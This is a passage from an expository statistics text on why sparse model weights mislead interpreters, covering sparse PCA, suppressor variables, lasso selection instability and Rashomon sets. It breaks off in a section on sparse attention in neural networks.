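In ordinary principal component analysis, W and P are the same table. To see why, take the weights v of one component, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. They satisfy Σv = cv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the variables and c is the variance of the component score. The loading of a variable is the slope from regressing it on the score, which is its covariance with the score divided by the score's variance. For all variables at once, this gives

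loadings = Σv / (vᵀΣv) = cv / c = v

Some versions of the method scale the scores differently, which makes a component's weights and loadings proportional instead of equal. Either way, they are zero for the same variables. But this depends on Σv = cv, which generally fails if the analyst forces some of the weights to be zero. Multiplying the weights by Σ then generally gives nonzero values where the weights are zero.

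Park and colleagues illustrate the split with three variables and two components. Variable 1 is 2 times the first component, variable 3 is 2 times the second, and variable 2 is 1.41 times the sum of the two components. The table shows the loadings on the first component, the weights Park and colleagues calculated for it, and a second set of weights that gives exactly the same scores.

| Variable | Loading | Calculated weight | Alternative weight |
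|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.13 | 0 |

The calculated weights include −0.13 for variable 3, which is unrelated to the component. The alternative weights are sparser, but they give zero to variable 2, which is closely related to it. They work because half of variable 1 is already the component. So either set could mislead a reader who assumes that a nonzero weight means a variable is relevant or that a zero weight means it is irrelevant.

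The literature's vocabulary makes this mistake easy. Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2004) introduced one of the most popular sparse versions of the method in *Sparse Principal Component Analysis*. They put a lasso penalty on the weights but called the result "sparse loadings". Merola (2021), in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis*, uses the term the same way and admits in a footnote that this creates ambiguity. An expert who sees a table of "sparse loadings" therefore has to check the formula to know whether a zero means that a variable is unrelated to the component or only that the computation doesn't use it.

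Whether sparse loadings or sparse weights are better depends on the purpose. In *A Guide for Sparse PCA*, Guerra-Urzola, Van Deun and colleagues (2021) compared six methods on two real data sets and on 10,800 simulated data sets for each of three kinds of underlying structure. They recommend sparse loadings for exploring which variables belong together, and sparse weights for summarising data in a few scores that preserve as much of the variance as possible. The simulations were easier than practice because every method received the true number of components and the true share of zeros.

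Their first real data set contains 500 people's answers to a 240-item personality questionnaire, with 48 items for each of five traits. Five ordinary components explained 24% of the variance. The best method with sparse weights explained 22%, but it gave nonzero weights to only three of the 48 neuroticism items. A psychologist who read these weights as a description of personality would conclude that neuroticism is barely a part of it. The best method with sparse loadings explained only 18%, but most of its components clearly matched a trait. The first, for example, had 64 nonzero loadings, 34 of them on neuroticism items.

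The second data set reverses the ranking. It contains gene activity measured by 43,893 probes in 13 males with autism and 14 without. Three components with nonzero weights for about a tenth of the probes explained 31% of the variance, compared with 32% for ordinary components, and the first sparse component separated the two groups. Three components with equally sparse loadings would have explained practically none of the variance. A variable whose loadings are all zero drops out of the reconstructed data, but one whose weights are all zero can still be reconstructed from variables that correlate with it.

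Sparse weights sometimes do reflect the structure of the domain. Park and colleagues analyzed 1,000 people's responses to another personality questionnaire, which had 120 items, each designed to reflect one trait. Most of the nonzero weights in each component belonged to a single trait, as did most of the nonzero loadings. When Park and colleagues simulated data with truly sparse weights, the methods they tested were poor at finding the zeros, even without noise. The scores were still mostly close to the true ones, because different weights can produce nearly the same score. With the gene data (reduced to 1,107 probes), they ran the method for sparse weights from two sets of starting values. Both solutions explained 36.6% of the variance, but they shared only 28.3% of their nonzero weights.

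### Dropping the small entries

Before these methods existed, analysts treated any entry below some cutoff as zero. Jorge Cadima and Ian Jolliffe warned against this in 1995, in *Loadings and Correlations in the Interpretation of Principal Components*. Their "loadings" are the coefficients that define a component, called weights here. According to Guerra-Urzola and colleagues, the objection is that a different subset of variables may approximate the data better than the ones with the largest coefficients.

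A small invented example shows how. Suppose a clinic computes a risk score as

score = 0.6 × body weight + 0.6 × waist + 0.5 × age

with all three variables scaled to variance 1. Body weight and waist correlate at 0.95, and age correlates with neither. Age has the smallest coefficient, so an analyst who wants a shorter formula will drop it. The remaining two terms account for 85% of the variance of the score. If he drops waist instead and raises the coefficient of body weight to 1.17, the two remaining terms account for 98%. Waist has a larger coefficient than age, but nearly all of what it contributes is already available from body weight.

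Merola gives a real example using students' results on 12 ability tests. The first component has its largest coefficients on telling straight from curved letters (38% of the total), addition (16%) and counting (16%), so a cutoff would probably leave these three. But a combination of just the letter and addition tests has a 0.98 correlation with the full component, so counting is unnecessary. Merola adds that the analyst chooses the cutoff subjectively, and that the remaining coefficients would have been different if the others had really been zero.

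A better method of searching for the subset doesn't necessarily find a more meaningful one. According to Merola, most sparse versions of principal component analysis favour variables that correlate strongly with one another and don't account for how well the component describes the rest. His own method selects the subset that explains the most variance in all the variables, which avoids variables that repeat one another. For the statistics of baseball hitters, the cutoff leaves a component made of seven career totals, such as hits, runs and times at bat, in nearly equal parts. Merola's method leaves two variables, career runs and the runs batted in during a single season. He concedes that some analysts may find the longer list easier to interpret. An efficient summary leaves out variables that agree with one another, but a psychologist naming a construct would usually want them.

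### Variables that cancel noise

The misleading weights in the examples so far belonged to variables with some connection to the score, but in a regression, even a variable unconnected to the outcome can get a large weight.

Suppose the clinic wants to predict a patient's average blood pressure at home. It has a cuff reading taken at the clinic, which equals the home pressure plus a rise caused by nerves. It also has a skin sensor that records the rise caused by nerves and nothing else. Nervousness at the clinic is unrelated to home pressure. The best model is

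home pressure = 1 × clinic reading − 1 × nervousness

with every quantity measured from its average. The model is short, its variables have names, and it predicts perfectly. A physician could easily summarise it as "nervous people have lower blood pressure at home". That is false, because nervous and calm patients have the same home pressure on average. Nervousness is a suppressor variable: it carries no information about the target alone but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable.

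Haufe and colleagues give an example in which one sensor on the head picks up a brain signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, x₁ = signal + noise, and another picks up only the disturbance, x₂ = noise. The best weights for recovering the signal are (1, −1), which are equal in magnitude even though only the first sensor picks up the signal. They write that one can infer from two nonzero weights only that the signal is present in at least one of the two sensors.

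A penalty on the weights won't reliably remove a suppressor, because the model predicts much worse without it. Suppose home pressure has a variance of 1 and the nervous rise a variance of 4. The full model has a squared error of 0, while a model that uses only the clinic reading has a squared error of 0.8 at best. If the analyst uses the lasso and gradually raises the penalty, both weights shrink at nearly the same rate. The weight of nervousness reaches zero only when the weight of the clinic reading has fallen from 1 to 0.11.

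Choosing the best subset can be even more misleading. Suppose we add a third variable, a single reading that the patient took at home, which equals the average home pressure plus random error with a variance of 1. If the model may use only one variable, the home reading is the best choice, with a squared error of 0.5. If it may use two, the best choice is the clinic reading and nervousness, with an error of 0, and the home reading gets a weight of zero. But the home reading has the highest correlation with the target of the three variables (0.71), while nervousness has a correlation of 0. An expert who took the nonzero weights as a list of what matters would include the variable that is unrelated to the target and leave out the best single predictor.

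A suppressor can also have a positive weight, and a larger one than the variable it helps. In the second example of Haufe and colleagues, a classifier has to tell two conditions apart from two measurements. The average of x₁ is 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the average of x₂ is 0 in both. The covariance matrix within each condition is

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The optimal weights are proportional to the inverse of this matrix times the difference between the averages, (3, 0), which makes them proportional to (1, 2). So x₂ gets twice the weight of x₁, although its distribution is the same in both conditions. Because the covariance is −0.30, noise that raises x₁ tends to lower x₂. Much of the noise therefore cancels in the sum x₁ + 2x₂, which has a noise variance of 0.42, compared with 1.02 for x₁ alone. The correlation with the correct answer rises from 0.83 to 0.92.

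Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix brings the truth back:

Σ × (1, 2) = (1.02 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (0.42, 0)

This is proportional to (1, 0), so only x₁ differs between the conditions.

The two measurements can come from the same place at different times. Haufe and colleagues also describe a classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus from brain activity before and after it. The change in activity distinguishes a response, so the activity before the stimulus can get a large weight, even though the stimulus can't have affected it yet.

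The weights are still correct. Among patients with the same clinic reading, pressure at home is one unit lower for each additional unit of nervousness, which is exactly the relationship that the weight of −1 describes. The physician's summary was false only because it left out the words "with the same clinic reading". But a weight in a larger model is conditional on every other variable in it, and few readers can keep such a condition in mind for even five or six variables.

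The weights are also the right numbers for checking the model rather than learning about patients. If the skin sensor reads two units too high, the predicted home pressure will be two units too low. A technician needs to know this, and telling him that nervousness is irrelevant would be dangerous. Suppressors don't weaken the case for readable models in high-stakes decisions, because that case rests on this kind of knowledge.

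### From weights to a pattern

Haufe and colleagues prove that every linear backward model has exactly one corresponding forward model, and they give a formula for its loadings, which they call an activation pattern. This general result explains why multiplying by the covariance matrix worked in the two-condition example.

Suppose that an analyst has weights W and computes scores ŝ = Wᵀx from the variables x, all measured from their averages. She wants a pattern A that describes how the scores show up in the variables:

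x = Aŝ + ε

The remainder ε must be uncorrelated with the scores, so that A captures everything about the variables that the scores can explain linearly. Multiply both sides by ŝᵀ and take the average over people, written E[ ]:

E[xŝᵀ] = A E[ŝŝᵀ] + E[εŝᵀ]

The last term is zero, and E[ŝŝᵀ] is the covariance matrix of the scores, Σₛ. On the left, ŝᵀ equals xᵀW, so E[xŝᵀ] = E[xxᵀ]W = ΣₓW, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the variables. Therefore ΣₓW = AΣₛ, and

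A = ΣₓWΣₛ⁻¹

With a single score, Σₛ is a number, and the pattern is each variable's covariance with the score divided by the variance of the score. The same formula gave the loadings of a principal component above. In the two-condition example, Σₓ should strictly be the covariance of all the data together, which adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of x₁. This changes the product from (0.42, 0) to (2.67, 0) but leaves its direction the same.

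When the input variables are uncorrelated and share a scale, as in the first section's clinic, multiplying by Σₓ only rescales the weights, so they are safe to read as a pattern. But Haufe and colleagues say that the variables in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

In the blood pressure example, the clinic reading has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, nervousness has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The table compares the full model with a score that is just the clinic reading.

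| Score | Weights (clinic reading, nervousness) | Pattern (clinic reading, nervousness) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic reading − nervousness | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Clinic reading alone | (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) |

Making the weights sparser made the pattern denser. Both patterns are right, because the first score contains only home pressure, which is unrelated to nerves, while the second mixes home pressure and nerves.

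This is why a penalty on the pattern differs from a penalty on the weights. An analyst may have good reason to believe that a signal shows up in only a few variables, for example because one small brain region produces it. She can build this belief into the model by first computing the scores and then choosing the pattern a that minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − aⱼŝᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|

where i runs over people and j over variables. This is a lasso with the roles exchanged, because it predicts the variables from the score. It sets aⱼ to zero if variable j hardly varies with the score. The usual lasso predicts the target from the variables and sets a weight to zero if the prediction can do without that variable. Haufe and colleagues point out that a penalty on the weights does amount to some assumption about the pattern, but that the assumption depends on the covariance matrix and is hard to work out.

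The pattern also has limits. In ordinary least squares regression, the weights are w = Σₓ⁻¹Cov(x, y), where Cov(x, y) lists the covariance of each variable with the target y. Multiplying by Σₓ gives Cov(x, y) back. So, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge, the pattern of an ordinary regression contains only what the analyst could have found by comparing each variable with the target separately. The pattern also describes association, not cause. In the pneumonia data, asthma was associated with survival, so the pattern would have been as misleading as the model. And if a model predicts poorly, its score is mostly noise, and the pattern shows where the noise is. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking the model's accuracy before interpreting the pattern.

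### How often the weights mislead

Two-variable examples prove that weights can mislead, but not that they usually do. Haufe and colleagues tested a larger case by simulating 64 sensors in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the two left corners and a disturbance in the two upper corners, so they overlapped in the upper left. The signal made up 10% of the data, the disturbance 60% and random noise 30%. They generated 100 such data sets with 1,000 measurements each. On each data set, they trained three classifiers to tell two conditions apart: one with no penalty on the weights, one with the lasso's L1 penalty and one with ridge regression's L2 penalty. They then correlated the weights with the true pattern of the signal.

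| Classifier | Correlation of the weights with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.44 |
| L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| L2 penalty | 0.76 |

The L1 penalty produced sparse weights, but they resembled the true pattern less than the dense weights from the L2 penalty did. Haufe and colleagues then used their formula to convert the weights of the three classifiers into patterns, which correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99 regardless of the penalty. The covariance of each sensor with the target, which requires no classifier, matched the true pattern equally well.

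All three classifiers gave large weights to sensors in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were stable enough across the 100 data sets to pass a significance test. An analyst who checked the model by refitting it on new data would have found the same sensors again, because they helped classification each time despite carrying no signal.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that penalties, including those that produce sparsity, cannot make the weights of such models more interpretable. This seems a little too strong, because both penalties in their own results brought the weights closer to the truth, though not close enough for a surgeon to rely on.

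Patterns and weights from real recordings can be checked against physics, because the electrical activity of a small source in the brain spreads to the scalp in a predictable way. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythmic signals from a 59-electrode recording of a man resting with his eyes closed. A single source could explain each signal's pattern almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.98. For the corresponding weights, the best correlations were only between 0.27 and 0.56.

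Later work studied the same problem in methods that explain more complicated models than linear ones. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2022), Wilming and colleagues built data with known suppressors and found that most of the popular explanation methods they tested couldn't distinguish these from informative variables. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a two-variable example, much like the one with weights (1, 2), and showed that most of the methods they studied must give the suppressor some importance whenever the noise is correlated. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen proposed a remedy that approximates a complicated model by a linear one near a single case, then converts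 the linear model's weights into a pattern.

The most reassuring evidence comes from Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience: nonsense?* They used semi-simulated data, based on real recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, and varied the strength of the signal and the number of electrodes it reached. Irrelevant electrodes did not always get misleading weights, and in most cases they were unlikely to get high ones. This is compatible with the 64-sensor simulation, in which the disturbance overlapped with the signal and was six times as large. The harm suppressors do depends on how much noise the variables share, which differs between fields.

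An analyst can check this for a given model by listing each variable's weight next to its covariance with the predicted score. In the blood pressure model, nervousness would stand out, with a weight of −1 and a covariance of 0.

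## Whether the same variables would be chosen again

Comparing weights with covariances can reveal a suppressor variable, but the comparison uses the same patients whose data were used to fit the model. Next year the clinic will have different patients, and a lasso fitted to their data may keep different variables.

### Two measurements of one cause

Suppose body fat raises blood pressure, and the clinic measures body fat in two equally noisy ways, by waist circumference and by upper-arm skinfold thickness. The two measurements have a correlation of 0.95. The clinic also records salt intake, which is unrelated to body fat and has a smaller effect on blood pressure. It fits the lasso to 250 patients in spring and to 250 others in autumn, with every variable, including blood pressure, scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

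| Variable | Spring: correlation with blood pressure | Spring: lasso weight | Autumn: correlation with blood pressure | Autumn: lasso weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waist | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Skinfold | 0.48 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Salt | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The lasso leaves a variable's weight at zero if its covariance with the unexplained part of blood pressure is below a threshold that depends on the penalty, here 0.15. In spring, waist has the highest correlation with blood pressure and gets a weight of 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. Skinfold's remaining covariance is then 0.48 − 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.148, just under the threshold, so its weight stays at zero. Salt is uncorrelated with waist, so its covariance stays at 0.20 and it enters the model. In autumn, skinfold has the highest correlation, so it enters the model and waist is left out. The difference of 0.02 between their correlations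 determines which one is chosen, and it is about what chance alone produces in samples of this size.

A physician who saw only the spring model might conclude that fat around the waist raises blood pressure and fat on the arms does not, and she could probably think of a mechanism. A colleague who saw only the autumn model would conclude the opposite. In both models, the zero coefficient means only that one measurement adds little once the model includes the other.

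Statisticians had long noted that the lasso tends to keep one variable from a highly correlated group. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, give what they believe is the first proof. In their setting, the outcome depends on a hidden cause and, slightly less, on a variable that the analyst observes directly. The analyst also has two measurements of the hidden cause, each with a little independent noise that shrinks as the sample grows. As she lowers the penalty from a level at which every weight is zero, one of the two measurements enters the model first and the directly observed variable enters second, with a probability that approaches 1. Each measurement has the same chance, close to 1/2, of entering first. The theorem covers a narrow case, because if the hidden cause had a much larger effect, both measurements could enter before anything else.

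The same thing can happen in real data with far more variables. Two economists used the lasso to predict home values in the 2011 American Housing Survey from 150 variables. They then randomly divided the data into ten parts of about 5,000 homes each and refitted the model on each part. Every fit left out more than half of the variables, but the selection varied, and few variables were consistently included or excluded. Prediction accuracy hardly changed from part to part. Variables such as floor area and the number of rooms can largely replace each other in a prediction. The model fitted to the original sample left out the number of dining rooms, and a reader could easily take this as a finding about what buyers pay for.

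When variables are highly correlated, an ordinary regression shows that their weights are uncertain by giving them large standard errors. But a zero weight from the lasso looks the same whether the variable is irrelevant or was narrowly passed over for a correlated one.

### When the lasso finds the true variables

If the outcome really depends on only a few of the recorded variables, the lasso will find them under a condition that Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, call the irrepresentable condition. To check it, take an irrelevant variable and predict it from the relevant ones by ordinary regression. Reverse the sign of each coefficient that belongs to a variable with a negative true weight, and add the coefficients up. The total must lie strictly between −1 and 1, and this must hold for every irrelevant variable. As a formula,

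|C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

where C₁₁ is the covariance matrix of the relevant variables, C₂₁ contains the covariances of the irrelevant variables with the relevant ones, and sign(β₁) lists the signs of the true weights as 1 or −1.

Zhao and Yu prove that if the condition holds by a fixed margin, the lasso with a suitable penalty correctly identifies which coefficients are zero and the signs of the others, with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. If the condition fails, no choice of penalty achieves this, however large the sample.

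Their smallest example has three variables. The relevant ones, x₁ and x₂, are independent with variance 1, and the irrelevant one is

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

where e is independent noise, also with variance 1. If the true weights are 2 and 3, the total is ⅔ + ⅔ = 1.33 and the condition fails. The covariances of the three variables with the outcome are 2, 3 and 3.33, so the lasso picks the irrelevant variable first. Zhao and Yu simulated 1,000 observations and found that the lasso never dropped it again as they lowered the penalty.

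Shrinkage causes the lasso to select x₃ as well. Suppose the lasso gave nonzero weights to x₁ and x₂ alone. It would shrink both, so the covariance of each with the unexplained part of the outcome would equal the threshold. The covariance of x₃ would then be ⅔ + ⅔ = 1.33 times the threshold, too high for a weight of zero. More data would make the estimate of this ratio more precise but would not lower the ratio itself. If the true weights are −2 and 3, however, the covariances of x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs and cancel in x₃, whose covariance is then 0, and the lasso selects the right model.

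It is hard to check whether the condition holds for a given data set, because doing so requires knowing which variables are relevant. But if only the number of relevant variables, q, is known, the condition is guaranteed to hold when every correlation between two variables, positive or negative, is smaller in size than 1/(2q − 1). For five relevant variables the limit is 0.11, which few medical data sets would meet. Zhao and Yu also generated random covariance matrices and counted how many satisfied the condition. With 32 variables, 83% did when 4 variables were relevant, but only 1.3% did when 16 were. With 256 variables, of which 32 were relevant, 19.5% did. Random matrices differ from clinical data, but these results suggest that the lasso is likely to select the right variables mainly when very few are relevant.

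Even if a clinic's data met the condition, the problem with waist and skinfold would remain, because the theorem applies only when the true variables are in the table, and body fat itself is not.

### The conflict between sparsity and stability

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, prove more generally that an algorithm cannot be both sparse and stable, a result they call a no-free-lunch theorem. As they define the terms, an algorithm is sparse if, when two variables are exact copies of each other, it has a solution that gives a nonzero weight to at most one of them. It is stable if removing any one person from the data changes the model's error on any new case by only a small amount, which shrinks as the sample grows.

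An extreme version of the clinic example shows why sparsity and stability conflict. Suppose that waist and skinfold agree exactly in 1,000 patients. The lasso can put all the weight on either one, with the same fit and the same penalty. Now add a patient with an average waist, a thick skinfold and high blood pressure. Her data break the tie, and the lasso puts the weight on skinfold. One patient can therefore move all the weight from one variable to the other, which changes the prediction for anyone like her. The same would happen with 100,000 tied patients. Ridge regression, which uses a squared penalty, divides the weight equally between the tied variables, and the extra patient shifts the weights only slightly as long as the penalty grows in step with the sample. Xu and colleagues contrast the lasso, which cannot be stable, with ridge regression, which is stable but not sparse.

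The theorem shows that no sparse method can be stable on all data. But it judges stability on the worst data anyone could construct, so a sparse method may still behave well on the data a clinic actually has. It also concerns the stability of prediction errors, not of the list of chosen variables. In the house-price exercise the lists changed while the accuracy stayed the same, and in the clinic the spring and autumn models give nearly the same prediction for most patients. The theorem does not imply that sparse models predict badly, or that a ridge regression would give the physician a truer account of blood pressure.

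### The Rashomon set

The clinic's two models both belong to its Rashomon set. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define this set for a class of models F, a reference model f_ref and a margin ε as

R(ε) = { f in F : expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of f_ref + ε }

The loss can be squared error, for example, and the reference can be the best model in the class or one already in use. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

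Suppose waist and skinfold each have a correlation of 0.49 with blood pressure in the whole population, and salt again has 0.20. The best linear model uses all three and has a squared error of 0.714. The best model with only waist and salt has an error of 0.720, and so does the best one with only skinfold and salt. With a margin of 0.01, all three models are in the set.

Fisher and colleagues measure how much a model relies on a variable by shuffling its values among people and dividing the new error by the original error. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the variable. For the model with waist and salt, shuffling waist raises the error from 0.720 to 1.200, a ratio of 1.67. For the model with skinfold and salt, the ratio for waist is 1. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the lowest and highest ratios in the Rashomon set, a range they call model class reliance. For waist, this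 range runs from 1 to at least 1.67, so the data are compatible with both physicians' stories without favoring either.

Some statements do hold for every model in the set. Every linear model within the margin uses salt, because leaving it out raises the error to at least 0.754, and every one uses at least one measurement of body fat. An expert could rely on these statements more safely than on anything specific to a single model. Fisher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the COMPAS reoffending score. They searched for the highest and lowest reliance on race and sex among models that reproduce the score fairly well, and concluded that race, sex and their possible stand-ins are probably not its dominant factors. They did not need access to the COMPAS model, but they had to assume that at least one of their own well-performing models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

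### Counting votes

The most common remedy for instability is to refit the model many times. In stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed in 2010, the analyst draws many random halves of the data, runs the lasso on each, and keeps the variables selected in more than a set share of the halves. This limits the number of variables selected by chance.

Stability selection fails on the clinic's problem, though. If waist is chosen half of the time and skinfold the other half, each has a share of about 0.5, while salt has a share close to 1. With a threshold of 0.6, the analyst keeps salt and drops both measurements of body fat, the stronger cause. Faletto and Bien prove that this happens in their setting and also show it in a simulation with 100 variables. Ten were measurements that each had a correlation of 0.9 with a hidden cause, ten had weak effects of their own, and eighty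 were noise. Any of the ten measurements would have predicted the outcome better than any other variable, but many of the weak variables had higher shares. For most model sizes, stability selection predicted worse than the plain lasso.

Faletto and Bien's solution is to count selections for groups of variables. The analyst puts waist and skinfold in one cluster and records how often the lasso selects at least one of them, which in this example would be nearly always. She then replaces the cluster with an average of its members, so the model contains "body fat" and "salt". Averaging also cancels some of the noise, and the best weights are inversely proportional to each measurement's noise variance.

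Averaging the variables in each cluster is the most natural remedy when they really measure one thing, but the analyst has to supply the clusters. She can take them from domain knowledge or estimate them from correlations. Correlations don't show whether two variables measure the same cause or separate causes that tend to occur together. If smoking and drinking were strongly correlated and only smoking did harm, averaging them would obscure which one was harmful, which is what the physician wanted to know.

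Another approach removes the correlations before selection. Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025), in *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, go through the variables in order, subtract from each one whatever the earlier ones already explain, and apply the lasso to what remains. They report more stable selections, and show that the instability affects small sets of variables as well as large ones. The weakness is that the selection depends on the order of the variables. In their toy example, one variable is exactly 0.8 times another, and the lasso keeps whichever comes first, so they begin by ranking the variables by how well they predict the outcome. In the clinic, that ranking would depend on the same difference of 0.02.

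### Returning several models

All of these methods end with a single model. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) considers two relevant variables that each have a near-copy, and argues that it is more natural to report all four models that use one variable from each pair. A model with all four variables would be redundant, and reporting only one of the smaller models would hide that either variable in each pair could have been chosen.

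*Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (Adrian, Soloff and Willett, 2025) gives a procedure that can select more than one model when the data don't clearly favor one. The analyst fits the model to many random subsets of the data and counts votes for whole models instead of individual variables. Choosing the model with the most votes would be unstable if two were nearly tied, so the inflated argmax returns every model that would become a clear winner after a small shift in the vote shares. It returns a model if the vector of shares is within a distance ε of another vector in which that model leads all others by at least ε/√2. With a suitable ε, it returns two models for shares of 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, and one for shares of 1/9, 1/9 and 7/9.

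Adrian and colleagues prove that if the analyst removes one data point at random and repeats the procedure, the old and new sets of models will usually share at least one model. The analyst chooses the tolerable failure rate and calculates ε from it. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data's distribution and holds even if none of the candidate models is true.

The method was tested on measurements of 11 proteins in 759 cells, where a model is a sparse graph of which proteins are directly related. Each cell was left out in turn to count how often the new set of graphs had none in common with the original set.

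| Method | No graph in common | Average number of graphs |
|---|---|---|
| One fit of a lasso for graphs | 45.3% | 1 |
| Graph with the most votes | 11.2% | 1 |
| Stability selection | 1.3% | 1 |
| Two graphs with the most votes | 0.8% | 2 |
| Inflated argmax | 0.8% | 1.58 |

With a single fit, leaving out one of the 759 cells changed the graph almost half of the time. The most frequent graph won only 9.3% of the votes and the runner-up 8.5%, and they differed by one connection. Testing that connection in a follow-up experiment would be a better use of the result than interpreting only the most frequent graph. However, stability selection was nearly as stable on these data while returning just one graph. The guarantee also covers only the loss of a single data point, a much easier test than a new sample of cells, and one shared model is enough to satisfy it.

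A pool of models can also give experts a choice. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, present an algorithm that produces many short scoring sheets for the same task. It finds one accurate sparse model, then tries replacing each of its variables by another. It keeps a replacement if the loss rises by no more than a set margin, usually 30%, and refits the weights. Finally it converts every model in the pool to whole-number points. Two of the resulting sheets estimate the risk that a breast lesion is malignant:

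| Finding | Points on one sheet | Points on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Sharply defined margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiky margin | 2 | 2 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 | 3 |
| Oval shape | −2 | not used |
| Age 45 or over | not used | 1 |

On test data, the sheet with oval shape ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one 85.3% of the time (counting ties as half), and the other sheet did so 85.9% of the time. A radiologist given only the sheet with oval shape might take it as evidence that an oval lesion is reassuring, while one given only the other sheet would have no reason to consider oval shape.

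Liu, Zhong and colleagues suggest that users choose the model that best fits their domain knowledge. This is sensible for a tool, and it would let a hospital reject a sheet that treats asthma as protective. But if a radiologist picks a sheet because it matches her views, the match is not evidence that she was right, and her choice may reflect preferences that have nothing to do with medicine. The pool of models she chooses from is also just a sample of the Rashomon set, because the algorithm starts from a single model and swaps one variable at a time.

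### Choosing a model for accuracy and stability

Analysts usually set the penalty for accuracy alone, but they can also take stability into account. In *Sparsity Is Better with Stability*, Baldassarre, Pontil and Mourão-Miranda (2017) tested this on brain scans of 16 men who looked at pleasant and unpleasant pictures. The models predicted from each scan which kind of picture the man was seeing, using 122,128 voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. Baldassarre and colleagues fitted each model 16 times, leaving out a different man each time and testing the model on him.

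They compared several criteria for choosing the penalty. One was accuracy alone. The others were based on the best compromise between accuracy and agreement among the refitted models, measured by either the voxels they used or the correlation of their weights. Stability alone would be a useless criterion, since a model that always uses the same single voxel is perfectly stable but predicts nothing. The table gives average results for the lasso and for the elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty to the lasso so that correlated variables can enter together. Overlap is the number of voxels that two models share, divided by the number in the larger model. The last column gives the overlap minus the amount expected by chance.

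| Method and criterion | Accuracy | Voxels used | Overlap | Overlap beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, accuracy only | 86.3% | 0.64% | 53% | 52% |
| Lasso, accuracy and overlap | 82.1% | 0.25% | 59% | 59% |
| Lasso, accuracy and correlation | 83.8% | 0.27% | 67% | 66% |
| Elastic net, accuracy only | 88.0% | 84.1% | 77% | 2% |
| Elastic net, accuracy and overlap | 84.1% | 3.0% | 84% | 81% |

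When lasso models were chosen for accuracy alone, any two shared about half of their voxels. That is poor agreement, because they also shared 14 of their 15 training subjects. Two separate groups of men would probably have given less. Adding a stability criterion raised the overlap but lowered accuracy by about two to four percentage points. Baldassarre and colleagues found that this loss was not statistically significant for the criterion based on overlap. The elastic net gained much more from the added criterion. Its most accurate version used most of the brain, so its 77% overlap was almost entirely due to chance. The version chosen for both accuracy and overlap used 3% of the voxels, and these were mostly the same from model to model. That was still twelve times as many voxels as the corresponding lasso used, so the sparsest map was not the most reproducible.

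The methods agreed better on regions than on voxels. Under the criterion of accuracy and overlap, the lasso, the elastic net and two methods that favour groups of neighbouring voxels ranked essentially the same five regions highest. These included areas for vision and areas that researchers associate with emotion, as expected with such pictures. A claim about regions is therefore easier to defend than one about particular voxels. A neuroscientist would still have to show that these regions carry the signal, because a suppressor can get a large weight in sample after sample.

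## Sparse features and sparse weights inside neural networks

In clinical models, every input variable had a name before anyone fitted the model. A neural network that processes text also starts from readable input, but each layer turns the words into long lists of unnamed numbers. One layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, represents each token (a word or part of a word) by 2,304 numbers. To explain such a network, researchers need units they can name and a short list of those units, and they have tried to use sparsity to get both.

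### Sparse attention

An early attempt applied sparsity to attention. In many text networks, an attention layer takes a weighted average of the internal representations at all positions in the text, with weights that sum to 1. The usual formula gives every position some weight. A later formula, sparsemax, sets many of the weights to exactly zero, and its users hoped the few remaining positions would show which words had determined the output.

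*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* tested this on classifiers of film reviews and newsgroup posts. The study measured a word's influence by how much the output changes when the numbers encoding the word change slightly, and measured each internal representation's influence the same way. The table gives the rank correlations between attention weights and influence for one set of film reviews. The transformer is the type of network behind today's language models, and the recurrent network is an older type that processes text in sequence.

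| Network | Attention | Correlation with influence of internal representations | Correlation with influence of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Recurrent network | Sparse | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Transformer | Ordinary | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Transformer | Sparse | 0.92 | 0.44 |

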